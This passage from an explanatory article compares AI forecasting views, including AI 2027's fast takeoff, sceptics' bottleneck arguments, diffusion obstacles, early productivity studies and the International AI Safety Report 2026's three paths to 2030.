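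For sceptics who think present methods are wrong, the capability crux is about direction. The version of this view most damaging to AI 2027 is that present AI lacks the creativity to invent the methods that would replace it. If so, automating all the coding at a company would not start an intelligence explosion, because researchers would run experiments faster but still have to wait for a human idea. Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at whether models trained for $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar tasks, rather than whether they keep improving on benchmarks. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to tell real generalisation from skilful reuse of training data.

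People who think AI will eventually automate AI research disagree about takeoff mainly in how fast they expect it to be. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI automates coding. People who expect persistent bottlenecks allow a decade or more between fully automated research and superintelligence, because ideas get harder to find or because experiments need more chips. Their wait is roughly ten times as long, though it starts from a slightly different point.

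Even here, definitions can create disagreement. Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls it fast only if it takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A year-long intelligence explosion would be "moderate" by Bostrom's definition but could be fast or slow by Christiano's, depending on how much AI had already changed the economy. Sarma and colleagues think even AI 2027 may be compatible with a gradual takeoff.

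They recommend tracking the share of AI research that AI does. A rising share would be some evidence for the story, but not decisive evidence. If each new improvement is harder to find than the last, companies may need to automate more and more research just to keep progress at its present rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor differ from AI 2027 mainly on the diffusion crux. Some of the obstacles they have in mind, such as the time firms need to reorganise, could only slow change, while others, such as laws that keep people in charge of certain decisions, could prevent some changes altogether. Those who expect rapid diffusion answer that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, could adapt itself to each firm and solve its own deployment problems.

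Evidence from weaker AI doesn't settle this. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In another experiment, consultants at Boston Consulting Group did more and better work with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities, but much worse work on tasks outside them. Research in Denmark found very little effect on the labour market up to early 2024. These results fit slow diffusion, but they also fit the early years of a technology whose benefits arrive only after firms reorganise. They also come from systems that are now well out of date.

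The cruxes are linked. Lifland said on AXRP that if AI automates coding within a year, that step must have taken relatively little computation and few new ideas, so the next steps will likely require little of either too. Someone who expects coding automation early should therefore also expect a faster takeoff. Forecasters who disagree modestly about when coding will be automated can disagree much more about when superintelligence will arrive.

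A rapid takeoff could also happen without rapid diffusion. A company might develop superintelligence while most firms were still learning to use older models. Economists looking at productivity figures would then see a normal technology, even though what researchers saw inside the company was close to AI 2027.

### Three paths to 2030

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible paths for AI progress by 2030. Progress could slow or stop, perhaps for lack of data or energy, it could continue at its recent rate, or it could accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. The first path fits the view of sceptics about capability, and the third is the one in AI 2027.

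All three paths describe what AI can do and leave out how quickly people will use it. Bengio and colleagues treat adoption separately and find it uneven. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and in some countries more than half the population used AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Fast progress by 2030 could therefore change some countries much more than others.

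People from both camps contributed to the report. Kapoor was in the writing group, as was Tom Davidson, whose work on takeoff inspired much of the AI 2027 model. Narayanan was a senior adviser and Lifland an informal reviewer. They agreed that all three paths are plausible, but they could do so whether they gave the third a 2% chance or a 50% chance, and the report's summary includes no estimate of how likely any of the paths is.
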